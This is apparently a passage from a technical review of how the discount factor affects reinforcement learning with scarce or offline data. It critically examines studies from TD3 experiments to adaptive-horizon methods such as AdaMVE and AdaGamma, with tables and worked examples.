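In 2020, Amit and colleagues trained agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with tasks such as making a four-legged robot run. They used TD3, an algorithm in which a critic network estimates the values of actions and an actor network learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Each agent had at most 200,000 steps of experience and spent the first 10,000 only exploring. The researchers scored the final policies by their undiscounted reward, so the evaluation discount factor γ was 1.

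They tried 21 planning discount factors between 0.1 and 1 without an L2 penalty. They also tried 17 strengths of L2 penalty on the critic's weights with the discount factor fixed at 0.999. The main text reports 20 training runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes per run, but the appendix gives 100 runs and 10 episodes.

With 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 did best. This was already common practice for these tasks, so the study does not support lowering the discount factor further at that budget. With fewer steps, lower values were generally better. The study's example is Ant, the four-legged robot, with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of five steps. L2 helped less than a lower discount factor on some tasks and more on others, especially with few steps.

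Fewer steps also meant less training, because the agents made one update per step. A TD3 critic learns from targets computed with a slowly changing copy of itself. At every second update, the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic. Even if the critic always matched its targets, the estimated value of a constant reward would need about 400/(1 − γp) updates to get 63% of the way from zero to its final level. This is 400,000 updates when γp is 0.999 and 40,000 when it is 0.99. The table shows how far the estimate would get within two step budgets, after subtracting the exploration steps.

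| Planning discount factor | 50,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% |

A lower discount factor could therefore do better on a small budget just because its estimates settle sooner, even if the agent did not overfit. This can't be the whole explanation, since L2 at a discount factor of 0.999 sometimes did better than any lower discount factor when there were few steps. A shortfall in the estimates that was the same for every action would also do no harm. Stopping data collection after 50,000 steps while continuing to update the networks could separate the two causes. If the best discount factor then rose, slow learning was at least part of the problem.

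Amit and colleagues recommend choosing the discount factor by a grid search for each environment and amount of data. Trying all 21 values once at the largest budget takes 4.2 million steps. The same number of steps could instead train a single agent on 21 times as much data, so the search makes sense only if the chosen value also works on other tasks or a simulator can replace the real environment.

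### Small datasets with noise

Hu and colleagues used D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in 2022. Its scores run roughly from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one. To imitate scarce and poor data, the researchers took 50 trajectories from a policy of medium quality and added up to 100 fragments of random behavior. They then trained BCQ, the method they had imitated in their random environments, and two others that also had some protection against overrated actions:

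- TD3+BC adds a penalty to TD3 for departing from the recorded actions.
- COMBO generates extra transitions from a learned model and lowers the values of the ones it trusts least.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the score at a discount factor of 0.99. The second is the score at 0.95, or at 0.9 for BCQ and COMBO in Hopper. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Robot | Noisy trajectories | BCQ | TD3+BC | COMBO |
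|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 59.6 → 51.5 | 62.0 → 52.2 | 26.1 → 65.5 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 53.7 → 51.8 | 60.9 → 45.7 | 27.9 → 63.1 |
| Walker2d | 50 | 20.3 → 52.4 | 4.3 → 46.8 | 27.2 → 69.6 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 18.6 → 52.1 | 2.1 → 46.6 | 13.3 → 70.7 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.8 → 40.3 | 52.5 → 51.0 | 1.5 → 53.5 |
| Hopper | 10 | 47.9 → 41.0 | 15.4 → 47.9 | 1.2 → 56.5 |
| Hopper | 50 | 12.7 → 44.1 | 3.0 → 47.0 | 1.0 → 48.6 |
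| Hopper | 100 | 1.0 → 41.6 | 1.5 → 46.3 | 1.3 → 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 40.2 → 42.1 | 45.3 → 46.9 | 32.6 → 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 39.5 → 40.2 | 45.7 → 47.3 | 32.3 → 29.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 50 | 36.5 → 37.8 | 45.9 → 47.3 | 31.1 → 28.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 35.4 → 36.4 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 30.0 → 29.3 |

The lower discount factor raised the score in 24 of the 36 comparisons. In Walker2d and Hopper, it often turned a useless policy into a working one. In HalfCheetah it changed little, though it made COMBO slightly worse every time. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this contrast. An episode ends when Walker2d or Hopper falls over, so a small flaw in the policy can lose most of the score, whereas a HalfCheetah episode continues after a fall.

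In Walker2d and Hopper, the lower discount factor hurt both BCQ and TD3+BC on the datasets without noise, which were the smallest. It helped these methods only after the researchers had added more data. This pattern doesn't fit the simple account that a shorter horizon is better when data are scarce.

The bound on the loss in Hu and colleagues' paper does not predict the collapse at 0.99, which they attribute to poor coverage. Apart from a logarithm, the bound depends on the data only through C/N, the coverage coefficient divided by the number of transitions. In the tabular case, C/N depends on how many times each state-action pair occurs, rather than on its share of the data. Adding random trajectories can't reduce any of these counts, so it can't raise C/N. The bound therefore hardly changes, while the score of TD3+BC in Walker2d falls from 62.0 to 2.1. The collapse must have a cause other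 than a shortage of information about good actions. Possible causes are the penalty in TD3+BC, which also pulls the policy toward the random actions, and instability in the critic.

Another experiment kept 100 noisy trajectories and varied the number of medium-quality ones from 0 to 1,000. The best discount factor for TD3+BC rose with the number of trajectories, as the theory predicts. But the share of noisy trajectories also fell, from all to one in eleven, so the rise could be due to better data as much as to more data. The search covered only values from 0.89 to 0.99, so it could not have found a higher best value.

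They also varied the penalty strength in TD3+BC together with the discount factor, using a HalfCheetah dataset of medium and random fragments. The best discount factor rose with the penalty strength, which suggests that the two can partly replace each other. But pure imitation of the data scored 0.0 on this task, and a suitable combination of the two settings did better than adjusting the penalty alone.

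### Large datasets

Hu and colleagues claim that a lower discount factor can supply all the pessimism when data are plentiful. They tested this on the full D4RL datasets with an algorithm called SAC-N. The table compares results for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, with 0.9 in place of 0.95 for the door task. The last four tasks use Adroit, a simulated robotic hand.

| Dataset | Score at 0.99 | Score at the lower value |
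|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 48.7 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 26.7 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, replay of training | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| HalfCheetah, expert policy | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Adroit pen, expert | 3.6 | 97.1 |
| Adroit door, expert | 2.2 | 106.4 |
| Adroit hammer, expert | 65.5 | 100.6 |
| Adroit relocate, expert | 0.4 | 0.5 |

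The lower discount factor did better in every case, and in two of the Adroit tasks it raised performance from failure to expert level. In Hopper, however, SAC-N scored no more than 23.1 on any dataset, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

The description "without other pessimism" is overstated, because SAC-N trains N critics and uses the lowest of their estimates, which penalizes actions on which the critics disagree. N was 2 in HalfCheetah but 50 in Hopper and Adroit. Hu and colleagues themselves list such ensembles among the conservative methods in their introduction. The Adroit results therefore show the effect of a lower discount factor combined with another source of pessimism.

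The HalfCheetah results also suggest that the transition estimates were not the main problem. SAC-N scored lower on the dataset that combines medium and expert trajectories than on the medium one at both discount factors, even though the combined dataset is larger and contains better behavior. More data should improve an agent's knowledge of where its actions lead, so the problem probably arose in training the networks.

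The last experiment used AntMaze, where the four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the end. An offline method called EVL scored 45.7 in the largest maze with a discount factor of 0.98 and 37.8 with 0.99. In the two smaller mazes, the differences were within the spread between runs. These scores are some evidence that a somewhat shorter horizon can help even when rewards are sparse, but the reduction in the discount factor was small.

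### Longer horizons in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has paid more attention to the drawbacks of a short horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, December 2025) studies an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. The genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits by testing candidates and learning only how many bits of each are right. At every iteration, the agent decides how many candidates to generate. Its reward is the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of tests, so the undiscounted total reward measures the running time.

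This task is useful because simulated data are easy to generate and theorists have derived good policies for it. A good run takes about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 steps for 100 bits. With the standard discount factor of 0.99, DDQN, an algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, did well on 50 bits but fell behind on longer strings. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the episodes had become longer than the horizon of 100 steps.

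The experiments used five discount factors with several versions of the reward. One version subtracts a constant from the reward at every step to encourage exploration. The table gives results for 200 bits. Running times are in tests per bit for the best policy found; the theory-derived policy needs 6.24. The training score is the area under the learning curve, which is lower when the agent finds good policies early and keeps them.

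| Discount factor | Running time, plain reward | Training score, plain reward | Running time, shifted reward | Training score, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 5.91 | 7.12 | 5.91 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 5.86 | 5.72 | 1.43 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 5.27 | 5.81 | 4.41 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 5.61 |

With the plain reward, the agent did best with little or no discounting. With the shifted reward, a discount factor of 0.99 was best by both measures, and training without discounting went about as poorly as training at 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering the whole episode and learning stably.

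The constant doesn't affect the transitions, so the implied prior alone can't explain why the best discount factor changed. But because this task ends, the constant can change which policy is best. If the constant is 5, the penalty for an iteration that runs one test rises from 1 to 6, while the penalty for one that runs 16 tests rises from 16 to 21. This favors fewer, larger iterations, which may explain some of the change in the table.

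The researchers suggest that the failures arise in training, because the constant can shift the values by as much as its size divided by 1 − γp, and networks have trouble learning such large numbers. They measured the gradients, the signals that adjust the network's weights, and found them much larger at discount factors of 0.99 and above than at 0.9. But training went best at 0.99, so large gradients alone can't explain the failures. The gradients also leveled off at a discount factor of 1 instead of exploding, which makes sense because the constant can shift a value by at most 150 times its size in an episode of 150 steps.

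PPO, which adjusts its policy directly from sampled returns, by contrast did not become reliable at higher discount factors. On 100-bit problems, the variance of the returns stayed near 20 at a discount factor of 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length without discounting. Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties partly to this variance. A lower discount factor can thus make one algorithm's training more stable even when another algorithm needs a higher one for the same task.

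### Distant goals

A horizon that ends long before the goal is useless to a robot that is rewarded only for reaching it. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote that lowering the discount factor "is not feasible" in such tasks, but they said this while discussing related work and did not test it. The discount factors in their experiments control how distant the training goals are, not how the agent plans.

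The argument behind the remark is sound for neural networks, although it would not be for an exact planner. If nothing is random and the only reward is 1 at the goal, the shortest route is best at every γp above zero, so exact planning with a short horizon loses nothing. But the difference in value between an action that leaves the goal d steps away and one that wastes a step is

γpᵈ × (1 − γp).

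For a goal 500 steps away, this difference is about 0.0007 at a discount factor of 0.998, 0.00007 at 0.99, and less than a trillionth at 0.95. A network that also has to output values near 1 close to the goal can't resolve such small differences. The difference is largest when γp = d/(d + 1), which makes the effective horizon d + 1 steps, one step more than the distance to the goal.

Zhou and colleagues note that raising the discount factor also causes problems: errors accumulate as the critic learns from its own estimates, and single actions are hard to judge over a long horizon. They kept the distant goals and added a teacher, a policy trained only on nearby goals. An existing method copied the teacher's actions, and they also trained the new policy to respond to changes in the robot's state as the teacher does. In an offline benchmark where a robot arm moves cubes, the success rate rose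 from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but was only 3% with four.

A long horizon can be hard to learn even when the critic doesn't learn from its own estimates. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that followed an action from other states. The discount factor determines how far ahead those later states are, with an average of 100 steps at 0.99, 200 at 0.995, and 1,000 at 0.999.

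Success rates on tasks such as long mazes and cube towers were low at all three discount factors. Park and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon exposes the network to more distant states and makes near goals harder to distinguish from far ones. Their own method kept the discount factor at 0.99 and linked short stages through waypoints, choosing the number of waypoints for each goal. Ten stages averaging 100 steps each cover 1,000 steps. This method did much better than raising the discount factor.

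Some researchers set the discount factor by the length of the task alone. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, a method that teaches robots from demonstrations and further practice, took over a rule from earlier work:

γp = (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), kept between 0.95 and 0.995,

where T is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps, this makes the effective horizon one fifth of the episode. A reward at the very last step then keeps only about 0.6% to 0.7% of its weight, whatever T is. That may be acceptable if a competent robot finishes early.

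This rule gives the same discount factor to an agent with ten demonstrations as to one with a thousand, whereas the studies of tabular environments found that the best value rises with the amount of data. Palenicek and colleagues did not present the rule as a result, and it is better evidence of how people choose discount factors in practice than of which choice is best.

### Overfitting or unstable training

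A neural network can give wrong values even with complete data, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. When a critic is trained on its own estimates, these errors can feed back into its training targets. A lower discount factor weakens this feedback.

For a minimal case, let a single weight w determine the values of two states, with V(s) = w and V(s′) = 1.03w. All the data consist of transitions from s to s′ with no reward. The correct value is zero, so any other w is an error. Each TD update changes the weight to

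w + α × (γp × 1.03w − w).

At a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1.02 times the current estimate, so every update increases the error, whereas at 0.95 the target is 0.98 times the estimate and the error shrinks. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the error after 1,000 updates is 7.2 at 0.99 and 0.12 at 0.95. Further observations of the same transition don't stop this growth, because each one repeats the same update. If the agent stored its values in a table, the target would stay fixed and the error could not grow this way.

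Offline datasets make this kind of feedback likely, since the critic often has to evaluate actions that are not in the data. Such feedback would also explain some of the most striking results of Hu and colleagues. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a prior that replaces only 4% of each transition distribution. A prior that weak can still matter over many steps, but runaway estimates are a simpler explanation for a score that rises from 3.6 to 97.1 on a large expert dataset.

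Lowering the discount factor is equivalent to imposing a prior only when the problem is solved exactly, and the discount factor can affect whether a network in training reaches an exact solution. Better scores at a lower discount factor therefore don't show that the implied prior was right, or even that the agent had been overfitting.

The equivalence suggests an experiment that could help separate the explanations. One agent would train with a discount factor of 0.95. Another would train with 0.99, but in 4% of its updates a state drawn at random from the dataset would replace the observed next state. In a task that never ends, exact planning would give both agents the same policy. If the benefit comes from the implied prior, both agents should improve by similar amounts, but if it comes from weaker feedback, the second should improve much less. In the two-state example, if the random states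 have estimates close to w, the second agent's error would still grow about sixfold in 1,000 updates.

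## Alternatives to one global discount factor

Someone has to choose the discount factor's value, whether lowering it helps by acting as a prior or by stabilizing a network's training. Most of the studies so far tried many values in an environment that the researchers could simulate or solve exactly. An agent that has only a dataset needs another way to choose γp, or another kind of regularization.

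### Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation

Statisticians usually choose a setting by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the fitting. Jiang and colleagues adapted this method to planning. They split the transitions at random into three equal folds. For each fold, they estimated a validation model from that fold and a training model from the other two. For each candidate γp, they computed the best policy in the training model and then its value under γ in the validation model. They chose the γp with the highest average value across the three folds.

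They tested this on 10,000 of their random MDPs. No fixed discount factor worked well for every amount of data, since low values lost too much when data were plentiful and high values did when data were scarce. Cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at every dataset size.

This result is better than one would expect from the quality of the validation models. Ten trajectories of ten steps contain 100 transitions, so each fold has about 33 transitions to cover 20 state-action pairs. Even if every pair is equally likely, about 18% of them will be missing from a given fold.

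Small validation models also give biased values, even when their transition probabilities are right on average. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the task continues after each step with probability 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.495) = 1.98. A model based on two observations estimates the probability of continuing as 0, 0.5 or 1. These estimates average 0.5, but the corresponding values of 1, 1.98 and 100 average about 26 when weighted by their probabilities. Jiang and colleagues warn that a short-sighted policy may look good in a small validation model because the model contains less randomness than the environment.

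A second, milder bias should make the chosen γp slightly too low for the full dataset, because each training model uses only two thirds of the data and the best γp rises with the amount of data.

The experiment is some evidence against Rathnam and colleagues' objection that datasets small enough to need regularization are too small to split. This evidence is limited because the experiment used random MDPs, where each action can lead to five of the ten states. One missing transition rarely cuts the agent off from a reward in these MDPs, but it can in River Swim.

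Even a well-chosen γp applies the same shrinkage weight to every state-action pair. The same procedure could instead be used to set the number of pseudo-counts in a fixed prior, which would shrink rarely tried actions more than frequently tried ones. Jiang and colleagues used the procedure only to choose the discount factor.

### A shrinkage weight for each state-action pair

Rathnam and colleagues calculate a separate weight for each state-action pair instead of tuning one for all of them. They choose the weight that minimizes the expected squared error of the pair's estimated transition probabilities.

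Suppose a pair has n observations and leads to each of N possible next states with true probability P(s′). The agent replaces a share ε of the observed frequencies with the uniform distribution, which has two effects on the estimate for s′:

- The observed frequency has a variance of P(s′)(1 − P(s′))/n, and shrinkage multiplies this by (1 − ε)².
- Shrinkage pulls the estimate toward 1/N, which adds a bias of ε(1/N − P(s′)).

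Adding the variance and the squared bias over all next states gives an expected squared error of

(1 − ε)² v/n + ε² b, with v = Σ P(s′)(1 − P(s′)) and b = Σ (1/N − P(s′))².

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which means (1 − ε)v/n = εb. Solving for ε gives

ε* = K/(K + n), with K = v/b.

The weight of a Dirichlet prior, α₀/(n + α₀), has the same form, so K is the best number of pseudo-counts for that pair. K is zero if an action always leads to the same state, because a single observation gives the right answer, and infinite if all next states are equally likely, because the uniform distribution is then exactly right. For an action that leads with equal probability to five of ten states, K is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the prior's best weight is 80% after 2 observations and 7% after 100.

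### Estimating the weight

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to estimate K as well. The simplest way is to put the observed frequencies into the formula, but this fails where shrinkage matters most. If an action has two possible next states and the agent has tried it twice, reaching the good one both times, the observed frequencies are 1 and 0. Then v and ε* are both 0, and the agent keeps its raw estimate that the action always succeeds. The same happens with any action the agent has tried only once, whatever its true probabilities. An action with 60 successes in 100 tries has K = 24 and a weight of 19%, so the agent shrinks that estimate even though it is more reliable.

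A better way is to average over the success probabilities p that are plausible given the data. If every p was equally likely beforehand, then after two successes p averages 0.75 and p² averages 0.6, so v = 2p(1 − p) averages 0.3 and b = 2(p − ½)² averages 0.2. Then K = 1.5 and ε* = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, which lowers the estimated chance of success from 1 to 0.79.

Rathnam and colleagues describe both versions. For the small environments and the cancer simulator, they use the second, with transition models sampled from the posterior.

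The method removes a tuning parameter, but its averaging needs a prior of its own, and the choice of prior can matter a great deal. With 256 states and a uniform prior over transition distributions, ε* is still about 0.99 after three observations of the same next state. An agent with this prior could also skip the formula and use the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error given the data. For the action with two successes, the posterior mean is 0.75, the same as under a fixed prior worth two pseudo-counts.

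### Results with estimated models

In the three small environments, the separate weights gave a loss close to the lowest that any single global setting achieved. Someone with only a dataset wouldn't know which global setting that was, so coming close without tuning is an advantage. In the cancer simulator, the method again came close to the lowest loss of both global methods. When the researchers calculated the weights from the true transition probabilities, the loss in the small environments was lower still, so errors in estimating ε* increase the loss.

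The researchers also built a continuous version of River Swim, where the state is a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.25 at the left end, 0.375 at the right end and zero in the middle. For each action, the agent predicts a single next state by kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar observations. The weight becomes

ε* = e² / (e² + (m − ŝ)²),

where ŝ is the predicted next state, e is its standard error, and m is the mean of the distribution to shrink toward. This gave a lower loss than any fixed ε, including zero. In this algorithm, a fixed ε produces the same policy as a lower discount factor, so the method also beat every discount factor tested.

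The environment suits the method unusually well. Half of all attempts to move right, and a quarter of moves to the left, send the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random, and the method shrinks toward this same uniform distribution. A single predicted next state can't represent these jumps, so mixing in the average value of all states may help by putting them back into the model, as well as by reducing noise.

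The formula also works poorly near the middle of the state space. If the predicted next state is exactly 0.5, ε* is 1 no matter how small the standard error is. The agent then replaces the value of the middle with the average over all states, even though the middle has the lowest reward. Rathnam and colleagues caution that the method depends on choosing a distribution that matches the environment.

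### Why the model-free versions failed

The same idea did not work for learning values directly. In fitted Q-iteration, Rathnam and colleagues chose each state-action pair's weight to minimize the squared error of its value estimate. They tried two versions of this error, one that counted every observed transition equally and one that counted every pair equally. Both versions did worse than the model-based method and worse even than a single weight for all pairs.

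The gap with the model-based method arose partly because the weights depended on unreliable value estimates. But calculating the weights from the true values did not close the gap, so there had to be another cause. An agent needs to know which action is better, and reducing the error of each value separately can destroy that information.

For example, suppose three actions lead to futures worth 6, 4 and 3. The agent overestimates them as 10, 8 and 6 but ranks them correctly, and its estimate for the average state is 7. The first two estimates get as close to their true values as shrinkage allows when they move all the way to 7, so both get a weight of 1. Moving the third toward 7 would make it less accurate, so it gets a weight of 0. The estimates are now 7, 7 and 6, and the agent can no longer tell the best action from the second best.

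Transition probabilities are less prone to this problem because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they cannot all be too high at once.

### Why not vary the discount factor instead?

Giving each state-action pair its own discount factor would be simpler, but doing so moves an uncertain action's value toward zero instead of toward the average. When values are negative, this favors the uncertain action.

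Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and two actions both lead to states with a value of −10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next state contributes −9 to each action's value. If the agent lowers the discount factor to 0.3 for the action it has rarely tried, the next state contributes only −3 to that action's value, so the agent prefers it. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would reverse this preference, even though it doesn't change the true optimal policy in a task that never ends.

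A discount factor that depends only on the state avoids this distortion between the actions available in that state, because it multiplies each action's future value by the same number. For the same reason, it can't directly stop an agent from preferring an action that succeeded in two of two tries to one that succeeded in 60 of 100. It can do so only indirectly, by changing the estimated values of the states that follow.

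### Adjusting how far to trust a model

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented an early method for varying the horizon, the number of steps an agent simulates, according to the accuracy of the model. After those steps, the agent switches to a value estimate learned directly from data. Since that estimate includes later rewards, a short simulation doesn't make the agent short-sighted in the way a low γp does.

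AdaMVE measures the distance between each predicted next state and the one that followed. It treats these distances as rewards and uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the total error over the next h steps from each state. It then averages the value estimates for different h, with weights proportional to exp(−error/τ). The experiments used τ = 0.01, so a simulation with an expected error of 0.05 gets less than 1% of the weight given to not simulating.

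In a grid with four rooms, Xiao and colleagues gave AdaMVE a model that was correct in three rooms and random in the fourth. AdaMVE almost stopped simulating in the fourth room and learned faster than DQN, which learns values with a neural network and no model. A version that always simulated five steps diverged. AdaMVE also beat both alternatives in a maze task with a physics simulator, using a model trained in a space without walls.

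When the agent had to learn the model and the policy together, the results were weaker and AdaMVE alone brought no improvement. It outperformed the other methods, including on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, only when the researchers trained the model on the half of each batch with the lowest expected errors.

Prediction error helps detect a plainly wrong model, but it is a poor measure of how much data supports the model. If an action has succeeded in both of its trials, a model that always predicts success has made no errors. AdaMVE then has no basis for relying on it less, just as the raw version of ε* gives no shrinkage.

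### Learning a discount factor for each state

AdaGamma (Wang et al., 2026) uses a small network to set a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 in each state. Training this network on the squared TD error made its output almost constant. Wang and colleagues instead trained it to make r + γ(s)V(s′) match a five-step return calculated with a separate reference discount factor. If r is 1, V(s′) is 50 and the five-step return is 49.5, the network should move γ(s) toward (49.5 − 1)/50 = 0.97. With this target, lowering γ(s) no longer automatically reduces the error, and the standard deviation of γ(s) across states rose from 0.0014 to 0.022.

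Letting the discount factor vary made little difference in that test, a navigation task with hazards. The average return was 27.2 with the new objective and 26.4 with the nearly constant discount factor.

The variation in γ(s) between states is also hard to interpret. If V were exactly right for the reference discount factor, the five-step return would on average equal r plus the reference factor times V(s′), so the best γ(s) would be the reference factor in every state. The differences between states must therefore come largely from inconsistencies in the value estimates, which may or may not reflect a lack of data.

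Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to PPO and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. The table compares AdaGamma's scores, averaged over five runs, with those for the usual discount factor of 0.99 and for the best fixed value they tried.

| Algorithm and task | Fixed at 0.99 | Best fixed value | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, navigation | 27.8 | 28.0 (at 0.98) | 28.3 |
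| SAC, Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,346 (at 0.98) | 6,908 |
| SAC, Ant | 3,101 | 3,779 (at 0.975) | 4,130 |
| PPO, navigation | 22.6 | 25.7 (at 0.999) | 26.3 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 412 | 456 (at 0.995) | 477 |
| PPO, Ant | 990 | 1,065 (at 0.998) | 1,172 |

AdaGamma had the highest score in every row, but a better fixed discount factor would have achieved more than 60% of the improvement in four of the six. AdaGamma's remaining lead is clear for SAC in Humanoid, where scores varied little between runs. For SAC in Ant, its lead of 351 is small compared with its standard deviation of 1,155. In the navigation task, AdaGamma reduced SAC's average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, although these costs also varied widely.

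The researchers also tested AdaGamma on JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery platform, to choose which coupons to offer. They divided about a million users evenly between SAC with AdaGamma and ordinary SAC for four weeks. AdaGamma produced a larger increase in orders per user, and the two groups' overall coupon discount rates differed by less than 0.1%, so larger subsidies can't explain the gain. But the trial compared AdaGamma only with ordinary SAC, so it doesn't show whether a better fixed discount factor would have done as well.

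A simpler method in the same study comes closer to measuring how well the data support an estimate. It trains two critics and lowers the discount factor in states where they disagree. With SAC, it scored higher than the best fixed discount factor in Humanoid (6,606) but lower in Ant (3,621). Critics often disagree more where data are scarce, but two critics trained on the same few transitions can agree and both be wrong.

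### Learning several horizons at once

Another approach uses several discount factors and adjusts their weights as the agent acts. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses ten tables of action values, nine with effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps and one without discounting. In each state, a gating network assigns weights to the tables, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The network learns by reducing the undiscounted TD error of that average.

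The motivation for these alternatives is that the best horizon varies by task, even with plenty of training. On a grid with 40 rewards in two clusters, an effective horizon of 16 steps was best when the clusters were tight and 32 when the rewards were more spread out. With fewer rewards, longer horizons did better.

In the main test, the agent faced three tasks in turn, each for 4,000 episodes:

- collecting 40 rewards worth 1 point each
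- reaching a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava
- reaching a 36-point jackpot before it disappeared, then collecting eight rewards of half a point each

Returns stayed between 36 and 40 across ten runs, comparable to the returns from the best single discount factor for each task. In the last task, the agent always learned to reach the jackpot but often missed some of the smaller rewards. In five of the runs, the network gave more weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone.

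The method replaces a search over discount factors, but Samiei and colleagues still had to tune other settings. They chose a different initial learning rate for each task and reset the learning and exploration rates whenever the task changed, so training relied on knowing when that happened. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the discount factor that produces the best policy has the smallest undiscounted TD error, which need not be true.

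The weights are also hard to interpret as a choice of horizon. For a constant reward of 1, the table with a discount factor of 0.5 has values of 2, while the one with 0.998 has values of about 500. The second table can therefore dominate the average even when its weight is small.

*Q(γ_H)* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for Q-learning. The agent learns each set of values with its own discount factor and the ordinary update. It mixes them only when it chooses an action, using an entropy-based measure of confidence in each state.

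### What each option needs and where it fails

None of these methods adjusts the horizon directly to the amount of data for each action. AdaMVE adjusts it to prediction errors, AdaGamma to inconsistent returns, and the mixtures to TD error or confidence. OPRIDE comes closer by lowering the discount factor at individual data points where value estimates vary most, but disagreement between estimates is only a proxy for scarce data. The methods that use the number of observations leave γ unchanged for planning and instead change the transition model or subtract a penalty.

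| Option | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated γp | Enough data to split | It shrinks all pairs equally, and small validation models misjudge policies |
| Fixed prior | A number of pseudo-counts and a plausible distribution | The distribution is wrong for important actions |
| Separate weight ε* | A distribution to shrink toward and a way to estimate K | Raw frequencies give no shrinkage after a few identical outcomes |
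| Count-based pessimism | Observation counts and a penalty size | Too large a penalty rules out good actions with little data |
| AdaMVE | A model and a record of its errors | A few lucky observations make a bad model look accurate |
| AdaGamma | Enough training to learn values and a discount network | It can't separate well-tested from poorly tested actions in the same state |
| Mixture of horizons | Enough experience to learn values at every horizon | The weights can settle on a poor horizon |

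For a small set of states and a fixed dataset, count-based options address the problem most directly and need almost no compute. The posterior version of ε* is most useful when there is too little data to tune a fixed prior, if shrinking toward a uniform distribution makes sense. In deep reinforcement learning, where simple counts are unavailable, searching over fixed discount factors is a sensible first step, since it captured much of AdaGamma's improvement without an extra network.
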